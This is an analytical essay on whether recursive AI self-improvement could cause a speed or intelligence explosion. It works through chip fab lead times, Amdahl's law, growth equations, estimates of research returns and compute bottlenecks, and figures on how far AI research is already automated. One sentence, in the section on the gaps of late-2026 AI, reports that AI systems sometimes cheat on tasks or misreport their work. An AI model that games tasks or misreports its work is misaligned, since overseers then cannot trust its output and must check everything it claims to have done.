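Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that dependence on humans limits how fast the loop can go, so a rapid speed explosion requires AI to automate most of hardware manufacturing. They think industry might already have automated most of it by the time AGI arrives. They also cite a view that a shortage of capable researchers holds back companies' research more than limits on physical experiments do. If that were true of chips, AI could remove most of the delay by thinking faster.

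Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much such automation can speed up the work. Infinitely fast AI can only double the pace if humans must still do half of the work, but can raise it 100-fold if they must do only 1%. Reducing the human share from 50% to 1% therefore raises the limit 50-fold. (Sotala and Yampolskiy mistakenly write "ninety-nine times".) People watching the early stages could easily underestimate the loop, because most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few human tasks.

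A factory step that takes a fixed time limits a speed explosion just as a human step does. Suppose each doubling of speed takes 24 months at first, and AI can shorten only part of that. The table shows how long ten doublings would take.

| Months per doubling that AI cannot shorten | Time for ten doublings | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 17 hours |
| 6 | 8 years | 6 months |
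| 12 | 12 years | 12 months |
| 24 | 20 years | 24 months |

A fixed delay turns singular growth into exponential growth. This can still be very fast, since doubling every six months multiplies speed about 1,000-fold in five years. But with a delay of 12 months, AI would run only four times as fast after four years. Whether a speed explosion could produce a hard takeoff therefore depends heavily on the chip industry's lead times.

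### How long chips take

Designing an advanced chip usually takes one to three years. Engineers do nearly all of this work on computers, so faster AI could greatly shorten the design time.

The design then goes to a chip factory, or fab, where silicon wafers pass through hundreds of processing steps. For 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation in mass production, this typically takes 120 days, according to van Gerven (2025), *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, promises 50 days, and 15 for urgent batches, by processing every wafer individually. These are still targets, as it plans to begin mass production in 2027. In *The Plateau Paradox*, SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, describes production times across the industry getting longer as processes become more complex.

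A new fab takes years to build. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and builders don't work around the clock. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, took nearly five years to build the first part of its Arizona site, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. One cause was a lack of skilled workers, and Gordon (2023), in *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*, reported that the company's chairman was considering flying in engineers from Taiwan.

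TSMC has since learned to build faster in Arizona. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025) reports that the company is trying to shorten construction of its second fab there to two years, with mass production in 2027. In July 2026 TSMC announced plans to build several more fabs in Arizona. Experience and money can shorten these projects, but even the quick ones take about as long as Yudkowsky's first doubling.

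Faster chips also depend on new manufacturing processes that make transistors smaller or better. For about two decades TSMC introduced one every 18 to 24 months, according to a trade article reposted by Allcom, but the intervals have grown. Its 3-nanometre process entered mass production at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025, three years later. Demand for AI chips was enormous over that period, but it has not brought the next process forward by years. TSMC responded to the demand by building capacity, and TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) counts five fabs due to start increasing 2-nanometre production in 2026.

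Process development is slow partly because engineers have to make trial wafers, measure them and try again. Suppose a new process needs nine complete rounds of trial wafers, each depending on the results of the last. At 120 days a round, the wafers alone take three years. At Rapidus's 50 days they take 15 months, and at its 15 days about four and a half months. Engineers already save time by testing single steps and by rushing trial wafers through the fab. AI could also reduce the number of rounds with better simulations, which may be its most valuable contribution to the whole loop. It can't eliminate the rounds unless the simulations become good enough to replace the experiments.

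AI could avoid most of these delays by designing new chips for an existing manufacturing process. A generation would then take little more than the time to make, package and install the chips, perhaps six months. However, most of the past improvement in AI chips has come from denser transistors, and a smaller part from better design. A few rounds of redesign might bring large gains, but each round would probably bring less than the last until a new process arrived.

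### More computing is not always faster computing

Forethought's March 2025 account of three feedback loops ranks the software loop as the one with the shortest delay. The chip technology loop is slower because each new design has to be manufactured, and the chip production loop is the slowest because new factories have to be built before they can make chips. Forethought expects both hardware loops to have room for many more tenfold gains before they reach physical limits.

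These gains increase the total amount of computing, but only some of them would make a single AI system think faster. The chip production loop adds more machines of the same speed, and better chips no longer speed up every calculation. Until the mid-2000s, each generation of processors ran faster than the last. Chips then became too hot to run much faster, so designers have mostly added more circuits that work side by side. The chip industry now mainly delivers machines that run twice as many chains of thought, but Yudkowsky's series requires each machine to run a single chain twice as fast as the previous machine did.

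Physics doesn't rule out very fast thought. Signals cannot travel more than 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, which limits how quickly distant parts of a computer can work together. But Chalmers argues that human thinking is unlikely to be close to the physical limit. His view is supported by the fact that a neuron sends at most a few hundred signals a second, while a circuit on a chip switches billions of times. Manufacturing delays would slow a speed explosion long before it used up this difference in speed.

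### What AI does in chip design today

Google's AlphaChip, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2021, was an early example of AI designing the hardware that AI runs on. It took less than six hours to decide where to place the large blocks of circuitry on a chip, a task that could take human engineers months. Google used it for several generations of its own AI chips, though other specialists disputed whether it outperformed the best existing software.

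In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs. It found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google included the change in a forthcoming AI chip. Later that year Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had led AlphaChip, launched Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design more fully. Their stated aim is a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips are used to build better AI.

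AI still handles a small share of the chip production cycle. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and six to make, package and install. If AlphaChip replaces two months of layout work, it shortens the cycle by about 7%. If AI did all the design work instantly, the cycle would shrink from 30 months to six, making it five times faster. Any further gain would have to come from faster manufacturing, packaging or installation.

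Better computers have helped chip engineers for decades without causing an explosion. In his 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers receiving computers from ten years in the future, and doubted that they would have made progress anything like ten times as fast. Their simulations would have finished sooner, but the engineers would still have thought at the same speed. A faster chip also speeds up an AI engineer's thinking, so the feedback should be much stronger than anything in the industry's past.

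### How spare hardware gives the loop a head start

A hardware overhang could speed up the early rounds. A developer with many spare chips could assign thousands of AI engineers to test different layouts of one design and check different parts for errors at the same time. This would shorten the design work but not the time the wafers spend in the factory.

The developer could also make each AI engineer faster by spreading the model over more chips. To produce a token, the hardware has to read the parts of the model it is using from memory. Suppose this takes one chip 30 milliseconds. Eight chips would each read an eighth and finish in under four milliseconds. But the chips have to exchange partial results many times for every token, and adding more chips doesn't shorten these exchanges. If the exchanges take one millisecond in total, the speeds are as follows:

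| Chips per copy | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 milliseconds | 33 |
| 8 | 4.75 milliseconds | 210 |
| 64 | 1.5 milliseconds | 680 |
| 512 | 1.06 milliseconds | 940 |

Increasing the number of chips eightfold, from 64 to 512, makes the model less than 40% faster. However large the hardware overhang, a single copy of the model would never exceed 1,000 tokens a second without faster connections between chips or a different model design.

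When Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that computer power doubles every two years, Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that this was untrue and that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read data from memory, was "rising hardly at all". Bandwidth has since risen a great deal, but more slowly than the speed at which chips do arithmetic.

Customers can already pay for faster AI. Leading models in 2026 typically produced about 50 to 150 tokens a second, which is 6 to 18 times the pace of human thought, estimated by Epoch AI at roughly eight tokens a second. In February 2026 Anthropic began offering a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that was up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the normal price. Operators usually save money by producing tokens for many users each time the chips read the model. Faster service costs so much more because each reading serves fewer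 users.

Special hardware can run models even faster. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that is less capable than OpenAI's best model. It produces more than 1,000 tokens a second, about 120 times the pace of human thought, on chips from Cerebras. Each chip is the size of a dinner plate and holds its memory next to its processors, so data travels a shorter distance.

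Software can raise speed too, as Sotala and Yampolskiy noted. In one common method, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the correct guesses, producing several tokens in the time it would normally need for one. A speed explosion that relied on such methods would need no new chips until programmers, human or AI, ran out of ways to save time on the existing ones.

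If AI engineers in Yudkowsky's series begin at eight times human pace, they skip the first three waits, which make up three and a half of the four years. With a fixed 12-month factory delay in each round, the same head start cuts the time to reach about 1,000 times human pace from 12 years to a little over seven. An overhang can therefore remove years from a speed explosion, but the factory delays remain in every later round.

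### What speed alone would give

If an AI as capable as a human expert only became faster, it would still think no better than the expert. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent for this reason. At 1,000 times human speed, the AI would do a year's thinking in under nine hours and a 40-year career's worth in about two weeks. It might solve any problem that a human expert could solve with enough time, but it would also share the expert's blind spots.

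Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected much faster thought to bring enormous change. People can solve many problems far faster than natural selection could because they can imagine the results of an action before trying it. Vinge thought that running these mental simulations at much higher speeds would be a comparable leap. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a participant in an online debate objected that human progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains. Growing populations, writing and trade can explain much of that acceleration, so faster thought is clearly not the only way to speed up progress. But the objection doesn't show that faster thought would have little effect, since nobody has been able to try it.

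How much a fast AI could achieve would depend on how often it had to wait for physical processes. At 1,000 times human pace, an AI engineer could do about 330 years of thinking while a factory made one batch of 2-nanometre chips. It would have good reason to spend much of that time on software, where it could test ideas without waiting for a new chip.

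## How would an intelligence explosion work, and can software alone sustain one?

A developer can run an improved AI model on the chips it already has, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first. If AI can keep improving AI software, an intelligence explosion could therefore happen on existing hardware. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder as the software improves.

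### Good's argument and its missing step

I. J. Good's 1965 argument, which Ord quotes, begins with a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

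Yudkowsky later emphasised that this loop differs from ordinary invention because a mind that can edit itself improves its own ability to make improvements, so each success can make the next one easier. Someone who builds a better telescope, by contrast, still has the same brain afterwards.

The improvements may stop or shrink. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can translate its own code. It may then run faster, but its output is the same as before, so a second pass gains nothing. Or suppose an AI designs a successor that is 10% better than itself, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

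*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines can design better machines. An explosion may not happen if new ideas become too hard to find, or if the self-improvement loop needs something that AI can't supply.

### A race between workforce and difficulty

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the race with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, running efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last. The table compares two rates at which the number of papers needed could rise.

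| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, a workforce that only doubles falls further behind each time, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling takes one and a half times as many, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doublings come sooner and sooner. In the example, efficiency would then become infinite after eight months. The break-even point is exactly twice as many papers for each doubling.

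### The growth equation

Most models of a software intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which quality improves. The equation leaves out training data and compute for experiments.

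The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be less than 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β describes how much harder research becomes as software improves. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. A company that relied on human researchers would have to keep hiring to maintain the same growth rate.

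Full automation changes this because better software then provides more research labour. If a doubling of A halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = c × A^(λ − β),

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down.

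Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, the returns to research effort: r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays at the same percentage rate if r is exactly 1 and slows if r is below 1. The number also has a practical meaning. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software quality doubles r times. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 when the number of papers triples and 1.7 when it rises by half. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

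### From today's pace to ten times the pace

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. These values are averages across three fields of AI research, based on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI article.

The difference λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for the efficiency of training. The growth rate has risen more than tenfold after nine doublings, which take

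4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The equation reaches infinity less than two months later, so it must stop being a good description before then.

The 17-month figure depends on an exponent that Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill say the data are too poor to estimate each exponent well, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between the exponents. If r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months when λ is 1 and 44 months when λ is 0.5.

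The example is also cautious because it starts at today's pace. The first AI that can do all of a researcher's work would probably arrive with enough hardware to run millions of copies, as the estimates for OpenAI suggest. Forethought's rough guess is that this larger workforce would quickly cut the doubling time for software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month, the nine doublings would take less than four months. A hardware overhang can therefore shorten an intelligence explosion from more than a year to a few months, even though it has no effect on r.

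### Estimating r from the history of AI

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing the growth of research with the growth of software quality. They measured research by the number of papers published each year on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured software quality by the compute needed to train a model to a given level. If this year's software needs a third as much compute as last year's, its quality has tripled by this measure.

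Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below the threshold, so the data are compatible with a loop that dies out.

A second method gives a lower estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill measured OpenAI's research inputs between 2022 and 2025 instead of counting papers. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of the research budget. With these weights, research inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, so r is about 0.96.

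Both methods miss some research inputs, because ideas spread between fields and organisations. Language models rely on a technique from computer vision, and OpenAI builds on university research that doesn't appear in its accounts. Research at universities has probably grown more slowly than at the leading companies, so including it would reduce the measured growth in inputs and raise r.

The true value of r could also be higher because most estimates cover only the first and longest stage of training. They leave out gains from later training and from the tools and instructions that developers build around a finished model. They may also understate the value of better researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, an AI that becomes more capable adds more to research than a count of its copies suggests.

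The strongest reason to expect a lower r is that compute grew very quickly throughout the period. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips to experiment on. Some software improvements also help only in very large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains at high compute than at low compute. On a fixed stock of hardware, researchers would have fewer opportunities to make such improvements.

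Forethought drew on a wider range of fields, mostly with earlier estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of the "satisfiability" type | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

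Forethought used these figures, with an allowance for the gains they leave out, to guess that r for AI software was between 1 and 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed. This adjustment is a judgement, and it moves the threshold of r = 1 from the bottom of the range to the middle. The historical record therefore makes a software intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but it is too weak to show that one is more likely than not.

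### How likely, how fast and how far

Forethought concluded that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" if AI automated all AI research and nobody intervened. Forecasters have been more cautious about how soon progress might accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey by METR, an organisation that tests what AI can do. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave it 8%.

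These answers predate most of the automation of 2026. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He was answering a different question, though, because an AI could build its successor without setting off an accelerating loop.

The speed depends heavily on r. Forethought assumed that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the first five still fit into about 300 days and make the software about 30 times as good. Forethought compares this with the current yearly improvement from better software and more hardware combined. Even a slowing feedback loop could therefore produce a year of very rapid progress, starting with AI that is already as good as human researchers.

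How far an explosion could go depends on how much software can still improve. No software can get unlimited work out of a fixed number of chips, so r must eventually fall below 1 and then to zero. Forethought expects the limit to be well above the level of the first fully automated researchers. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist.

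In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combined guesses about the initial acceleration, the value of r, and the distance to the limits to estimate the explosion's overall size. They gave a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes the contribution of growing hardware. Three years of progress in one would be extremely disruptive, but far slower than the near-vertical growth that the equation gives when r is above 1.

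### Tasks that AI cannot do

The equation assumes that AI can do every part of AI research. If people still have to do some of it, Amdahl's law limits the acceleration. Suppose people do a share h of the work, and AI does the rest s times as fast as people did. The whole job then goes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast as before. The 50-fold gain from reducing the human share from 50% to 1% assumes that AI takes no time at all. If AI works 30 times as fast as people, the same reduction raises the pace from 1.9 times the original to 23 times, which is a 12-fold gain.

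A few hard-to-automate tasks could therefore prevent an explosion while still allowing a large acceleration. If people had to do 5% of the work, research could go up to 20 times as fast, and at that speed a year's progress would take about 18 days. Research could not accelerate further until AI took over some of the remaining 5%.

AI may also improve some parts of the software much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues model a system that relies on two processes, of which AI can improve only one. Suppose each uses half of the computing power. As AI makes one process more efficient, the total computing power needed falls quickly at first, but it never drops below the half that the other process uses. They call this a growth spurt, and for months it could look like the start of an explosion. Spurts are most likely in work that a computer can check quickly and with little computing power,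 such as making code run faster.

The outcome depends on whether AI learns the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the bottlenecks these tasks create. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### How much of AI research AI does already

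AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much they use AI in their own research. The table shows figures reported by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 |
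| Code that each Anthropic engineer added per day | About eight times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% for a model tested in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that ran coding models for its own staff | 100 times as high in July 2026 as six months earlier |

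These figures show how widely the companies use AI, but they are a poor guide to how much faster research is going. Writing code is only part of the job, and an engineer can add eight times as many lines without making eight times as much progress. If AI did 26% of the existing work instantly, then by Amdahl's law, research would be only 35% faster. AI may also be doing some work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

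Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude in spring 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. People are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them, so the rise in these figures is more reliable than the figures themselves.

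Tests of AI systems also show rapid improvement. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take seconds. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long people need for them. This length doubled roughly every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete tasks that take people several months, which is long enough for many AI research projects.

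Late-2026 AI does a large and quickly growing part of AI research, but it still has clear gaps, so the equation for full automation doesn't yet apply. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work, so people have to check it.

### Has the loop started to sustain itself?

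A loop could sustain itself before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI alone is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, without more human researchers or compute. They multiply three quantities and check whether the result is above 1:

- the return to research, which is the same as r;
- the gain in research effort from each extra point of AI capability;
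- the number of capability points gained when software efficiency rises by a given proportion.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. From past models, they estimate that multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The product then exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

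The productivity gain so far appears to be smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero or unclear. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

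However, the recent gain may be much faster than the average. If productivity rose only 20% over the first eight points and then reached four times its original level over the next eight, the later gain would be 16% a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold depends on r. If r is 1.4, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the threshold falls from 15% to 11%. If r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, it falls to 8%, below the estimated gain of 9%. The calculation suggests that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, mainly because the fourfold gain is likely an exaggeration, but it doesn't show that the threshold is far away.

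Rapid progress would not show that AI research has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the feedback loop to an epidemic, which grows if each infected person infects more than one other. His reproduction number for AI is the extra research productivity from an improvement, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing this number. The number can also rise above 1 while progress still looks ordinary, because small gains take several rounds to build up. To estimate it, companies would have to measure how much each new model speeds up work on the next one, and they do not yet publish this information in a usable form.

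### More researchers or smarter ones?

Even clear evidence that r is above 1 would leave part of Good's argument unproven, because each of his machines is smarter than the last. In the simplest version of the equation, A measures how efficiently the AI runs, so r above 1 implies only what Ord calls a labour explosion.

Chan and colleagues offer a second version in which A measures training efficiency. A developer can use gains in efficiency to train a more capable model on the same hardware. To get the same equation, they assume that doubling training efficiency raises the AI researchers' output as much as doubling their number would, an assumption they concede is questionable. Forethought likewise converts intelligence into an equivalent number of workers, counting any capability improvement as a doubling if it raises AI's output as much as a doubling of efficiency would.

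For some tasks, a gain in capability can be converted into an equivalent increase in the number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study of trade-offs between training a better model and running an existing one for longer. They estimate from it that one point on the capability index is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more running compute. On this estimate, the 16-point gain since early 2025 would be equivalent to having anywhere from 11 to 120 times as many copies. The conversion fails for tasks that no number of copies could do. As Ho and Whitfill point out, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely hold a conversation, would probably have had little effect on the world.

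Intelligence is also hard to put on a scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo rating, the standard score for players. But Elo rises with the logarithm of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown exponentially. A claim that AI's intelligence is accelerating can therefore depend on the choice of scale, whereas a count of AI researchers per chip does not have this problem.

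Some measures of AI capability could reach infinity without the AI being superhuman. For example, the length of task that an AI system can complete would become infinite if the system never made mistakes on the kind of task being measured. The system might still be unable to learn quickly from a few examples or have original ideas.

The claim that software alone will produce qualitatively smarter AI therefore also depends on a huge AI workforce being able to turn its labour into new abilities. The history of language models partly supports this. GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, but it could write working code and translate between languages. If more compute can produce new abilities, software that gets more out of the same compute should be able to produce them too.

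But the premise is weakest where answers are hard to check. Much recent progress has come from letting models attempt problems and rewarding correct solutions, which works well for mathematics and code. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed in fields without a clear way to score results, even with unlimited compute. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

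AI research is itself unusually easy to check, since tests can show whether a change to the software improves a model's results. The loop could therefore keep running on narrow abilities while AI remained mediocre at judging people or running a company. Such an AI could also discover a better method of learning and apply it to the harder fields. Whether it would do so depends on what remains to be discovered, which an estimate of r from past efficiency gains does not measure.

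## Does an intelligence explosion need more hardware?

The growth equation behind the estimates of r leaves out the compute that experiments need. This could be a serious omission, because a change that seems promising often makes a model worse, and researchers find out only by training one. AI systems doing the research would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for their experiments.

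### One stock of chips for two jobs

Experiments already take up most research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. According to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), the rest of such budgets goes to trying out ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that the company never releases. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the share of research compute used to run AI researchers.

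The spare hardware of a company like OpenAI could expand its research workforce far more than its capacity for experiments. If the company used all its inference compute to run AIs as researchers, they could outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies by about 2,000 to one. If it used the same chips for experiments, its compute for training and experiments would rise by less than 80%, because that work already takes more than half of its chips. The chips freed at the end of a final training run would add only about 11% to its compute for experiments.

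Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, and each AI researcher needs one unit to run and one for experiments. The developer can support 50 researchers. If better software halves the compute needed to run a researcher but not the compute needed for experiments, the developer can support about 67. Further savings of this kind can never raise the number above 100, because each researcher still needs one unit for experiments, so the feedback loop soon stops adding to the workforce. If the software also halves the compute needed for experiments, the number doubles to 100 and can keep doubling with further halvings. Buying twice as many chips would double the number of researchers in either case.

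### What 100 times as many researchers could achieve

Real researchers do not each need a fixed amount of compute, because with fewer chips they can think harder about which experiments to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits how much research can be done, however many researchers there are. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding researchers can increase research without limit even if compute is fixed.

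Economists usually combine the two inputs with a formula that keeps σ constant. With equal weight on each, it is

F = [½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and F is the resulting research effort. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table keeps K at 1 and raises L, ignoring any losses from researchers duplicating each other's work.

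| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With 2,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 12 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | 650 | no limit |

A workforce 2,000 times as large could therefore make research hundreds of times as productive, or barely more productive. The value of σ matters more here than whether the developer can run 2 million or 20 million AI researchers.

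### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research at leading companies. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and inferred σ from how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a company with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per employee, while a company with σ = 0 will use the same amount as before.

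Wage data came from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices were based on the cost of renting chips. Staff numbers came from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees.

They then estimated σ in two ways. In the baseline version, they treated all research compute alike. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute can easily replace labour. In the "frontier experiments" version, they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest training runs. These runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies paid for the larger experiments anyway, which suggests that more staff could not replace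 them.

| Data used | σ, all research compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative results as similar to the main ones. However, 2.58 is above the threshold of 1 and 0.89 is below it, although the margin of error for 0.89 includes 1. So even the baseline version doesn't firmly establish that compute and labour are substitutes.

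The biggest weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other exploratory work used nine times as much compute as final training runs that year. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may not have. The problem is worse for the frontier version, because a constant ratio implies that each company could always run the same number of frontier experiments, so the data cannot be used to see how companies respond when that number changes.

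The two estimates have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour, so r would have to be above 3. None of their central estimates of r is close to 3.

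If σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort eventually stops the acceleration unless research gets easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that research would get easier, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

### Why better algorithms may not allow more experiments

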